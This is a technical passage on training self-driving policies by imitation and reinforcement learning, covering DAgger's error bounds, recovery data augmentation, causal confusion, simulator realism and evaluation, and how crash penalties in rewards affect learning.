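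Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the human would have done, so the car is still in the kind of situation that the recordings cover. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance that the first one happens at any particular step is at most ε. After that, the car may be somewhere that no recording covers, and nothing guarantees that the policy will ever act correctly again. A first mistake at step *t* therefore spoils at most T − t + 1 steps, counting the step itself, at a cost of at most 1 each. Adding up over the whole trip gives

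ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This sum is roughly half of εT². It can reach the full εT² if the mistakes cluster at the start of the trip, where each can spoil almost all of what follows. The general bound is therefore εT², which quadruples when the trip doubles in length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no better bound is possible in general, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. They also propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The engineer trains a policy on the expert's driving and then lets that policy drive. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the policy gets into. The engineer adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle.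 At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger's guarantee depends on the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Comparing a series of trips, each T steps long, shows why this helps. The expert drives the whole first trip. On the second, the learner drives one step before the expert takes over, on the third it drives two steps, and so on until it drives the whole trip alone. Each trip differs from the one before by a single step of the learner's driving. That step matters only if the learner chooses a different action from the expert's, which happens with an average probability of ε. If one wrong action adds at most *u* to a trip's total loss when the expert takes over to recover from it, the T differences add up to at most uεT.

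With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound for behavior cloning is 0.001 × 100² = 10, where the worst possible trip has a loss of 100. For a policy with the same error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, the bound is 0.1*u*. If recovering from a mistake adds one unit of loss, this bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for behavior cloning.

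These are worst-case bounds, not predictions of how a particular car will drive. A cloned policy whose small errors tend to cancel out may do far better than its bound of 10. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger because it uses the same ε for both methods, although a low error rate is harder to reach in the disordered situations a learner gets into than in the orderly ones a human driver encounters. DAgger's full guarantee also includes a constant that doesn't grow with T, and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to *u* times T.

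DAgger protects best against mistakes that a good driver could recover from. On an empty road, *u* is small because a competent driver can undo a 20 cm drift in a couple of seconds. Beside a pedestrian, a single wrong action may be impossible to undo. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's analysis of DAgger allows for this case, in which *u* can be as large as T. If *u* is 100, the bound in the example is 10 again, and DAgger loses its advantage over behavior cloning.

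### Showing the car how to recover

As Pomerleau had foreseen, ALVINN needed examples of returning to the middle of the road. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, he explains why he gave up the obvious way to get them, which was to have the driver swerve on purpose. Somebody would have had to switch the learning off whenever the driver steered away from the centre and on again for the return, or the network would have copied the swerve as well. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

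He created the swerves in software instead. A program made 14 more pictures from each camera picture, in which the van appeared to be somewhere else on the road. In the 1990 version that Pomerleau describes, the program chose random shifts of up to 1.25 metres to either side and random rotations of up to six degrees. The version in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* used fixed steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right.

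Each altered picture also needed a new steering direction, since the human had been steering from a different place. The program picked a target point on the human's path, some distance ahead, and calculated the arc that would take the van there:

r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

Here *r* is the turning radius, *l* is the lookahead distance, and *d* is how far to the side of the target the van would end up if it drove straight on. Pomerleau found that looking ahead by two to three seconds of travel worked between 5 and 55 mph. For the car that has drifted 20 cm at 30 mph, with 2.5 seconds of lookahead, *l* is about 33.5 metres and *d* is 0.2 metres, so the radius is about 2.8 kilometres. The car should therefore correct the drift with a barely perceptible turn, but ordinary recordings of centred driving would hardly ever show one.

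This repair took very little time. Altering a picture took no longer than shrinking it to the network's tiny format, which the software had to do anyway, and a person needed to drive for only about five minutes at 4 mph. Collecting the data put nobody at additional risk. However, the network learned from flaws in the altered pictures. Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip at the edge, and Pomerleau's first program filled the strip by smearing the nearest part of the image sideways. The length of the smear closely matched the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove poorly on the real road, where there was no smear. A better program extended the lane markings along the direction of the road, and the network trained with it made 37% less steering error on 100 real test pictures.

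NVIDIA's engineers replaced some of the simulated off-centre views with photographs. They mounted two more cameras behind the windscreen, to the left and right of the centre one, to record real off-centre views during normal driving. Software generated the views from positions in between and all the rotated views. The engineers labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the desired position and heading within two seconds. They measured how far human drivers wander and gave the simulated shifts twice that spread.

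The side cameras added little cost, because only the data-collection cars needed them and the finished network drove with the centre camera alone. But the software still had to treat everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues report that the distortions were not a big problem for training, but their network only had to stay in its lane. A policy that must also judge the gap between a van and a pedestrian would depend on the objects that this method distorts.

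ChauffeurNet avoids distorted pictures by planning the car's path on an overhead drawing of the road. A separate perception system makes the drawing from sensor readings and marks other road users as boxes. The car is easy to move in such a drawing. Bansal and colleagues took recorded paths, kept the start and end in place, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the points and discarded curves that were too tight to drive. In training, an altered path counted for a tenth of a real one, so that the network would not become prone to swerving.

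Some of the altered paths went off the road or through other vehicles, and the researchers kept these on purpose. Copying such a path would be disastrous, so they added losses that penalise the bad outcome itself. For collisions the loss is

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The plan is a grid of W by H points. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a given point, and Obj is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere, so the loss grows as the car's predicted position overlaps someone else's. Because the other road users' positions come from the recording, a path that would have forced a cyclist to brake hard gets no penalty as long as it misses where the cyclist actually rode.

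The altered paths are easy to produce and endanger nobody, but they require the overhead plan, and errors in the perception system carry over into it. Bansal and colleagues say that such changes would be difficult to make to raw sensor data. This limits the method now that companies are moving to networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Chitta and colleagues find that the same move has made it much more complex to train a policy on the consequences of its own actions, because the training requires realistic camera views for every place the car might go. The finished ChauffeurNet drove a real car and handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Its designers thought that highly interactive manoeuvres such as merging might still need reinforcement learning, and later methods such as BC-SAC combine imitation and reinforcement learning.

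All of these repairs depend on an engineer guessing which mistakes the policy will make. DAgger finds the mistakes by running the policy. Ross and his co-authors tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The controller steered five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. When it was trained only on a human expert's laps, the kart kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. DAgger collected one lap of data, about 1,000 examples, in each round. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. An earlier method by the same group, which shifts control from the expert to a random mixture of learned policies, still produced about two falls a lap after twenty rounds.

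In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned controller sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. Expert labels fill this kind of gap in the training data. ChauffeurNet failed in a similar way when Bansal and colleagues trained it by pure imitation. It would get stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

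DAgger does no harm in a racing game, where a kart can safely fall off the track. On a public road, it would be the most dangerous of these fixes, because an unfinished policy would have to drive into its own mistakes. It is also laborious, since a person has to say how they would steer a car they aren't controlling. Companies have a less risky version in takeover recordings, which show what a supervisor did after taking over from the system. These recordings provide expert labels for the recovery, and the supervisor limits how far the mistake goes.

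In a simulator, a program can serve as the expert driver. Chen and colleagues describe a system called Roach, in which an agent with access to the simulator's complete overhead map drives and collects training data for a policy that has only sensor input. The labels are plentiful and safe to gather. But the expert may brake for a pedestrian who is hidden from the learner's sensors by a parked van. The learner is then trained to brake when nothing in its input explains why, and may associate braking with something irrelevant.

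Altered recordings are the sensible starting point for an engineer with a limited budget. They are cheap and safe, and they address drifting, a problem in every cloned policy. They help much less with mistakes that depend on how other people respond. Correcting those mistakes requires training the policy on the results of its own actions, preferably in a simulator accurate enough to trust.

### Wrong lessons from good driving

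A policy can also learn the wrong cue from flawless recordings. Pomerleau trained the ALVINN network on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the direction it was trained on, but swerved from side to side when he sent it back the other way. The road was hard to tell apart from its surroundings, so the network had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left.

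Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanied the human's action but didn't cause it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine introduced the term in 2019 and illustrated it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the light can use it to predict the driver's braking almost perfectly. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it has no cue to start. If the dashboard is covered, the network has to detect the pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives better even if it predicts the recordings less accurately. Giving a policy more information can therefore improve its test scores on recorded driving while making it less safe on the road.

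De Haan and his co-authors proposed training a policy that can work with many different subsets of its inputs, then finding the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy act and observing how well it did. Both ways of finding the subset need information beyond the original recordings, because the light and the pedestrian are equally good predictors there.

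The car's own recent movement can mislead a network in a similar way. ChauffeurNet receives the car's past positions as an input. Bansal and colleagues explain that such a network can learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions show the car already slowing down. This works in the recordings because the human driver has begun to brake, but when the network drives, nobody brakes first and the car never stops. The researchers removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on the car's surroundings.

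The opposite failure is a car that never starts. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described it in 2019 after testing cloned policies in the driving simulator CARLA, and called it the inertia problem. A stopped car usually stays stopped for at least the next fraction of a second. Suppose a recorded driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system stores ten examples a second. The right action is to stay stopped in 299 of the 300 examples, so a policy that never accelerates from a standstill is right 99.7% of the time, regardless of the light's color. On the road, it would stop at the first red light and stay there after the light turned green.

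Codevilla's group tried to weaken the shortcut by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would have to use information from the scene. The failure can be harmful even though a stationary car looks cautious and won't run anyone over. Stranded robotaxis, for example, have blocked ambulances. A single error can also ruin a whole trip, because the wrong decision leaves the car in the same position and the policy then makes it again.

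Other faults come from situations missing from the recordings. A typical four-minute training run for ALVINN included few if any passing cars. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, the network could drive erratically when one appeared later. The remedy was to model how such rare scenes look so that the network could train on them too.

Crashes are much rarer than passing cars. ChauffeurNet's 30 million examples amounted to about 60 days of continuous driving, or around 43,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. At the American rate of one death per 91 million miles, a dataset of that size has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a fatal crash. Bansal and colleagues had no real collisions in their data. They concluded that the network could learn to avoid collisions only implicitly and that this would not generalise well, so they added the collision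 loss.

Nobody would want to fill the gap by recording more fatal crashes, and doing so would not help plain imitation, because the policy would copy the drivers who crashed. The recordings lack information about consequences. When a driver brakes for a child, the recording shows the braking but not what would have happened without it. The loss measures only how far the policy departs from the human's action, so steering half a degree too far left counts the same whether it would scrape a mirror or kill a cyclist. Behavior cloning does not account for the severity of errors unless engineers add a way to do so, for instance by giving certain examples more weight or penalising particular outcomes, as ChauffeurNet does.

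### Whether more recordings cure these faults

The early experiments are discouraging. More laps of training data did not improve the kart's cloned policy, and Bansal and colleagues at Waymo found that 30 million examples were not enough for pure imitation, even though separate systems handled perception and control. But the kart had a very simple controller and only one track, and the Waymo network dates from 2018. Much larger networks trained on far more varied driving might behave differently.

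The bounds give some idea of how much a larger dataset alone can help. More data should lower ε, and the bound for behavior cloning falls in proportion. To bring it from 10 down to 0.1 in the earlier example, the error rate would have to drop from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Longer trips require an even lower error rate to keep the same bound. With ε at 0.001, a minute of driving has 600 steps and a bound of 360, where the worst possible value is 600.

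Variety probably matters more than volume. In recordings from a very large fleet, some drivers will drift and correct, brake too late or squeeze past a badly parked van, which exposes the policy to situations that a careful test driver would never have produced. That should reduce covariate shift, but it does less for causal confusion. Recording ten times as many red lights also gives ten times as many examples of waiting, so a policy that never sets off is still right in 299 out of 300 examples.

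In 2025, researchers still did not treat these problems as solved. Chitta and colleagues describe the gap as fundamental to behavior cloning, because the policy trains on separate moments but then drives in a world where each action affects what it sees next. More recordings of this kind may make the effects of the mismatch less frequent, but they don't remove it. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) lists covariate shift among the unpredictable failures that make learned planners hard to trust. Hu, Chang and Wang argue for a competing approach based on classical control theory, so they have some reason to stress the weaknesses of learning.

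Both works are surveys. A direct test would train the same network on increasingly large datasets, let each version drive in closed loop, and count how often it drifts, stalls or hits something. Average results would not be enough, because a larger dataset could improve ordinary lane keeping while the car still failed to move off after stopping.

Companies' training choices are indirect evidence about the limits of imitation. Tesla has added a reinforcement learning stage even though it can draw on recordings from its customers' cars. This suggests that Tesla expected trial and error to bring gains that more copying would not have brought as easily. It doesn't prove that imitation had reached its limit, since a company might add such a stage partly for comfort or speed.

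## Building and checking a simulator

Training a policy on the results of its own actions works only as well as the simulator that calculates those results. If the simulated car stops in a shorter distance than the real one, the policy learns to brake too late, and nobody may notice the error until the policy drives on a real street. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference between a behavior, observation or anything else obtained in simulation and its real-world counterpart. A driving simulator has to supply the car's motion, its sensor readings, the other road users and enough rare events to learn from, and it can get any of them wrong.

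### Motion, sensors, traffic and rare events

nuPlan, a research simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, calculates the car's movement with a kinematic bicycle model, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Such a model merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. That is adequate for gentle driving but cannot represent a skid.

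Simulator errors can be large when a car is at the limits of its handling. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated with measured motion in manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a driver reverses at speed and swings the car round to face the other way. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. A policy trained in that simulator would learn little about the risk of tipping the car over in a hard swerve. Such errors could matter in ordinary driving too, because an emergency swerve around a pedestrian may be more like a J-turn than like lane keeping.

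A simulator's controller, the program that turns a planned path into steering and braking, can also cause failures. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim. When the plan required harder braking than the car could deliver, AlpaSim's controller used steering to keep the car on schedule, and the car spun. This happened in 32 of 433 test scenes until the researchers put their own software between the policy and the controller.

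Sensor input is hard to simulate well, so many simulators leave it out. nuPlan gives the policy the true position of every road user, so testing there doesn't expose it to location errors like those in the Cruise crash.

The simulated road users have to respond when the car does something new, and dangerous situations have to occur far more often than on a real street. Developers build such simulators in four main ways, often in combination.

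### Hand-built worlds

In CARLA, an open-source simulator, designers build the streets and vehicles as they would for a video game, and the traffic follows hand-written rules. Engineers know the exact state of every object in the simulation and can repeat a collision many times, changing only the weather. But they have to think of each kind of behavior before it can appear. If nobody has programmed a pedestrian who steps out, hesitates and turns back, the policy will never be trained on one. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) argue in *SimNet* that hand-coded road users tend to be unrealistic and rarely show enough variety. The images also look artificial, so a policy that learns to recognize CARLA's pedestrians may be worse at recognizing real ones.

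### Log replay and the car behind

Log replay avoids inventing traffic by putting the tested car into a recorded scene, where all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The traffic is perfectly realistic as long as the tested car drives exactly as the recorded one did.

A recording might show two cars travelling 20 metres apart at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). Three seconds in, the driver in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts a second later, brakes equally hard and stops with 6.6 metres to spare. A learned policy in the front driver's place might be more careful and brake two seconds earlier than the human did, because a parked van is blocking its view of the pavement.

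The replayed car behind keeps going at 13.4 metres per second because its driver had no reason to brake at that point in the recording. It hits the tested car 3.7 seconds after the policy starts braking, at a relative speed of 9 metres per second (20 mph). A real driver with the same one-second reaction time would again have stopped 6.6 metres short, so the simulator has recorded a serious crash that would not have happened. If training penalises the policy for this crash, the policy learns to slow down later beside parked vans.

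Bergamini and her colleagues trained a planner modelled on ChauffeurNet and tested it twice, first under log replay and then among simulated cars that had learned to react to other vehicles from about 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. The planner had 60 rear collisions under log replay and two in the reactive traffic. Some of the 60 were false alarms, in which the planner was driving slightly slower than the recorded human. In others, the planner had failed to set off at a green light, which was a real fault, but log replay counted it as a collision.

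Log replay also hid a fault in the planner. In reactive traffic, the number of scenes in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124, more than the missing rear collisions could explain. Bergamini and colleagues found that the planner would not start at an intersection unless the cars around it moved first. Replayed cars move as recorded even if the planner stays still, so log replay could not reveal this causal confusion. The simulated drivers, also trained by imitation, had the same flaw.

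Making the other cars react introduces new errors. The simplest repair is a formula. *scenario.center* (2024) describes a database that lets road users follow their recordings until a conflict arises, and then hands them to a driver model. nuPlan's reactive mode uses the Intelligent Driver Model for vehicles throughout:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, *s* the gap to the car in front, and s\* the gap the driver wants to keep. The constant *a* sets how hard the car can accelerate, and δ sets how gradually it eases off as it nears v₀. Halving the gap quadruples the last term, so the follower in the example would brake.

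But people don't drive by this formula. Dauner and colleagues gave the simulator the path a human driver had recorded, which had worked on the real street. It scored 94 out of 100 in replayed traffic but only 80 among cars driven by the formula. The path was the same both times, so the drop comes from the simulated traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, adds that a planner using the formula may have an unfair advantage in such traffic, because it shares its assumptions with the cars around it.

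Replay can still be useful in training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training among fully reactive traffic improved results by more than 23% in the first second of a test. Between four and six seconds, training among replayed traffic did better, probably because recorded cars don't drift into strange behavior as a simulation continues. An even mixture of the two was the most robust.

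### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

A policy that drives from camera images needs pictures from places where the recording car never was. Gaussian splatting produces them by rebuilding the street in three dimensions. The program represents the scene as a very large number of soft-edged, partly transparent blobs called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, color and opacity. It adjusts them until pictures of the blobs match the recorded camera images. To draw a new view, it projects the blobs onto the image from the new camera position and blends them from front to back:

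C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

C is the color of one point in the picture, and *c* and α are the color and opacity of each blob along the line of sight through that point. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.8, everything behind it contributes 20% of the color.

The result can look almost like a photograph near the recorded route. Image quality drops sharply further away, because no recorded image determined what the blobs there should look like. A recording car that drove straight past the parked van never filmed the pavement behind it, so if the policy swings wide, the simulator has to render that pavement without any footage of it.

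Moving objects are harder to reconstruct than buildings. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese car maker, gives the image quality of its reconstructions of Waymo's public recordings as 29.88 decibels for whole images and 25.81 for moving objects. This difference of about four decibels means that the squared error is about two and a half times as large for moving objects, the parts of the scene where a collision is most likely.

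Realistic images also don't make traffic react. In the AlpaSim tests by Gao and colleagues, the cameras showed reconstructed streets, but the other road users repeated their recorded movements. In a variation on the worked example, a policy stopped on time at an intersection but set off late, and a replayed car hit it from behind.

### Generated worlds at Waymo and Xiaomi

A world model is a neural network that generates, frame by frame, what would follow from an action. It doesn't need a recording of the place, so it can continue a scene in any direction and add things that no camera filmed. It can also produce errors that look realistic. Gaps in a rebuilt scene usually appear as holes and smears, but a world model fills the unseen space behind a van with convincing pavement, and may wrongly add or omit a pedestrian there.

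On February 6, 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the model to help its robotaxi service expand to more markets. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) explains that Genie 3 learned what the world looks like from a very large collection of videos, and that further training taught the model to produce lidar readings as well as camera images.

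Engineers can create a dangerous scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road layout and the other road users, or taking a real trip and changing the car's route. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant.

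Waymo claims that the model "maintains good realism and consistency" on new routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down. The published evidence is a set of example videos, with no measurements. Viewers can judge whether a generated elephant looks realistic, but not whether the simulated lidar readings match what a real one would return. Waymo probably has no scan of a real elephant in traffic for comparison. The same problem affects all generated rare events, because a generator is most needed for scenes with the least real data to check it against.

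Xiaomi has published much more. Its model, dated November 2026, learned from about 12.6 million video clips, of which roughly 78,000 (0.6%) were collected to teach it about crashes and other emergencies. About 37,000 of these came from CARLA and other graphics software. In CARLA, the team took ordinary routes and disturbed the behavior of the main car or an extra car placed beside it. Another 29,000 came from video generators. The team combined weather, road type, hazard and the driver's response into written prompts, corrected prompts with impossible reaction times or braking distances, and discarded bad videos by hand. The last 12,000 came from public footage, such as clips of real collisions.

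The finished model takes a map-like drawing of the road and its users and generates up to seven matching camera views. It also receives a Gaussian reconstruction of the scene as a guide, so it follows the recorded street where possible and generates only the rest. Xiaomi's examples include rocks rolling onto a mountain road and a car hitting the one ahead.

Some details in the report should worry a safety reviewer. Scenes with few or no people make up 97.7% of the driving clips. The final training stage, which produces the simulator, uses none of the 78,000 emergency clips, and Xiaomi acknowledges that the methods in this stage tend to reduce variety. Quality also declines as the videos get longer. The six-camera videos scored 19.62 at 21 frames and 58.90 at 211 on a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones.

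Xiaomi's main evidence that its simulator is realistic is a comparison with road tests. The team ran six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and in real cars, and claims that the versions ranked in the same order in both on two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The reported correlations are −0.88 and −0.84. The team does not explain the minus signs, which might arise if one test counts failures and the other gives a score that rises with good driving.

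A road comparison is the right kind of evidence, but six versions are very few. With only six points, a correlation of 0.88 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.99. A correct ranking could help Xiaomi choose between two versions, but Xiaomi still wouldn't know how often either would brake late on a real road.

Xiaomi also used the simulator to train a policy by reinforcement learning. In 1,000 test scenes, the trained policy collided in four, compared with 12 for the better of two policies without this training. It completed 96.3% of the scenes, up from 95.2%, and made almost the same progress. These are Xiaomi's own figures, and the collision counts are small. The test scenes were new, but they ran in the same world model that had trained the policy. If the model is wrong about something, such as how quickly other drivers yield, the policy could have learned to rely on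 that error, which would improve its results in this test.

One of Xiaomi's examples suggests that this is a real risk. A stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The untrained policy waits behind it and is rear-ended, while the trained policy drives around it. Xiaomi presents this as better driving, and it may be, but most drivers who come up behind a waiting car stop. If the car behind was following a recorded path, the crash was the same artefact as in the worked example, and the training may have taught the policy that waiting is dangerous.

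### Why agreement with a recording is a poor test

Open-loop tests only compare the policy's output with a recording of human driving, so they are repeatable, easy to run and need no simulated traffic. They would be a good substitute for simulation if policies that matched the human driver more closely also drove better.

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found the opposite on nuPlan. They trained a small network that received only the car's recent movement and the centre line of its route. Without information about other road users, it could not have braked for a pedestrian. It scored 86 out of 100 on agreement with the human driver, the highest of any method compared, but only 54 when it controlled the simulated car. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 on agreement and 77 on driving.

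This is partly because most driving is routine. Over eight seconds, a car that stays in its lane at a steady speed usually ends up near where the human did, even if it hasn't detected any other road users. A planner that chooses a different lane from the human can be several metres from the human's path and still be safe. The test also ends before small errors can accumulate.

Dauner's group won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a planner whose rule-based core scored 92 on driving and 42 on agreement. The group then added a learned component that changed only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, a part the simulator's controller never used. This doubled the agreement score to 84 without changing how the car drove. However, the driving score is also biased, because the core chose between possible paths using a formula very similar to the benchmark's scoring formula.

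Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in November 2026. They started from openpilot, an open-source Level 2 driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at intersections. They trained about 5% of its parameters with a variant of DAgger, in which a program with map access supplied examples of how to return to the path from places the policy had reached by itself. They called the result Lao Siji, Chinese slang for an experienced driver, and compared it with other policies on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM and in three closed-loop simulators.

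| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM (open loop) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | no | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | no | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | no | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | yes | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot as shipped | no | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

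Higher is better in every column. The policy with the best open-loop score ranks third or lower in every closed-loop test. Gao and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores reflect closed-loop ability only weakly, but they decline to calculate a rank correlation from six policies, two of which had trained in AlpaSim. That training explains much of the pattern in the AlpaSim scores and less of the pattern in the Odyssey scores, although 68 of the 100 Odyssey routes share recordings with Lao Siji's training data.

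A comparison within their own experiments avoids this problem. One version of the policy spent longer imitating human recordings and followed the human's path more closely than the other versions did. It also added more at-fault collisions and road departures than any other version that changed how much the policy learned from those recordings, although its overall score did not change measurably.

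Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. On HUGSIM, openpilot as shipped had the best collision score because it often stalled, completing only 22% of its routes on average. In AlpaSim, at-fault front collisions fell from 38 to 15 of the 433 scenes after the researchers trained openpilot on human recordings, but the closed-loop training that followed left them at about 15. This closed-loop training taught the policy how to steer but not how to slow down. The researchers say this choice suits tests with replayed traffic, so the simulator's limits shaped what the policy could learn.

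### What a reviewer should ask for

A regulator or an internal safety team can first check whether simulated traffic statistically matches recordings from the same kind of street, including the gaps drivers leave, how hard they brake and how often pedestrians step out. Developers often stop there, but log replay would pass this test perfectly. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in a popular Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic. The benchmark lets the traffic model control the tested car as well, so the model can coordinate all road users' movements to avoid collisions.

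Zhang and colleagues instead make the tested car depart from the recording, by turning elsewhere, shifting sideways or changing speed, and check whether the other cars respond sensibly. They selected 2,636 scenes in which replayed traffic would cause trouble, and the replayed traffic collided with the tested car in 83% of them. Because the scenes were chosen to be difficult, 83% is not the error rate of log replay in general. Simpler tests are also useful. Bergamini's group put a stationary car in front of moving ones, and their simulated drivers stopped in 97% of cases. They hit it in the other 3%, which is far more often than real drivers hit parked cars.

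Known crashes offer a harder test. With vehicle data from a crash like the one in San Antonio, a developer can rebuild the scene in the simulator, load the same software version and see whether it fails again. If the simulated car brakes in time, some part of the simulation is too easy, perhaps the sensor readings. The reviewer should choose some of the crashes and withhold them from the developer until the simulator is finished, since engineers can adjust almost any simulator to reproduce a crash they already know about.

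The most valuable evidence for a simulator is a forecast that road results later confirm. Before a supervised road trial, the developer should write down how many hard brakes, near misses and takeovers per thousand miles the simulator predicts for each kind of road. Checking only whether the simulator ranks several versions in the same order as road tests do, as Xiaomi did, is too weak to support a safety claim. Dangerous manoeuvres should be tested in safer conditions first, perhaps on a closed track or with a smaller vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small car indoors to compare pure simulation, two partly simulated set-ups and real driving. Mixed reality, which blends real and virtual elements, made the sensing more realistic without compromising safety. An indoor model car can expose sensing errors cheaply,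 but it can't show how a full-size car behaves at 30 mph.

Finally, engineers should check whether the policy exploits the simulator's errors. This check matters more with reinforcement learning, which favors any behavior that earns reward, including pulling into a gap in traffic that exists only because simulated drivers always yield. The reviewer should ask for the policy's results in a second simulator that a different team built on different assumptions. A large drop in performance doesn't prove exploitation, since the images may just look unfamiliar to the policy, but it shows where to investigate. Engineers should also watch the trips with the highest rewards, as well as the crashes, and repeat them with slightly slower brakes, drivers who react later and noisier sensors. Small changes like these will often make a policy fail if it depends on a simulator error, but a policy that leaves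 a sensible margin beside a parked van should still stop in time. One good trip is not enough, because some simulators give different results when they repeat the same run.

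## Writing a reward that does not accept crashes

A simulator can detect that a car has hit a pedestrian, but a designer has to decide how many points to deduct for the collision. Because reinforcement learning adds all the rewards together, enough progress can make up for any finite penalty, and the size of the penalty determines how much progress offsets an injury.

### How much driving pays for a crash

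Suppose the designer gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 points per crash. If the penalty is C points and a policy crashes once every D kilometres, it earns on average

reward per kilometre = 1 − C/D

If a reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points per crash, a policy that crashes every 100 km earns nothing overall, the same as a parked car. A policy that crashes every 200 km earns half a point per kilometre, so training will favor it over staying parked, even though someone who commutes 40 km a day would crash every five days.

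The break-even distance in kilometres equals the penalty in points. To reject any policy that crashes more than once in 800,000 km, which is 40 years of driving at 20,000 km a year, the designer has to set the penalty at about 800,000. That penalty guarantees only that a policy that crashes more often than this scores below a parked car. Suppose one policy averages 30 km/h and crashes every 1.6 million km, and another averages 60 km/h and crashes every 1.2 million km. The first earns 15 points an hour and the second earns 20, so training favours the second, even though it crashes more often per kilometre.

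### Why a huge penalty is hard to learn from

Let *p* be the chance of a crash in any one kilometre, and set the penalty at 1/*p*. Leaving out the points for progress, each kilometre scores −1/*p* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so

average = p × (−1/p) = −1

average of the square = p × (1/p)² = 1/p

variance = 1/p − (−1)² ≈ 1/p

With one crash per 800,000 km, the average cost is 1 point per kilometre, but the standard deviation is nearly 900 points. If the algorithm updates the policy after each batch of 8,000 simulated kilometres, about 99 batches in 100 will contain no crash and give an estimated cost of zero. Nearly all the others will contain one crash and give an estimate of 100 points per kilometre, which is a hundred times too high. Estimating the cost to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, or 80 million km with the policy held fixed.

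Policy gradient methods score whole trips and then make the actions from high-scoring trips more likely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that, until a crash occurs, these methods treat a reckless overtaking manoeuvre that happens to succeed as good driving. When a crash does occur, the update makes everything the policy did on that trip less likely, including the harmless parts.

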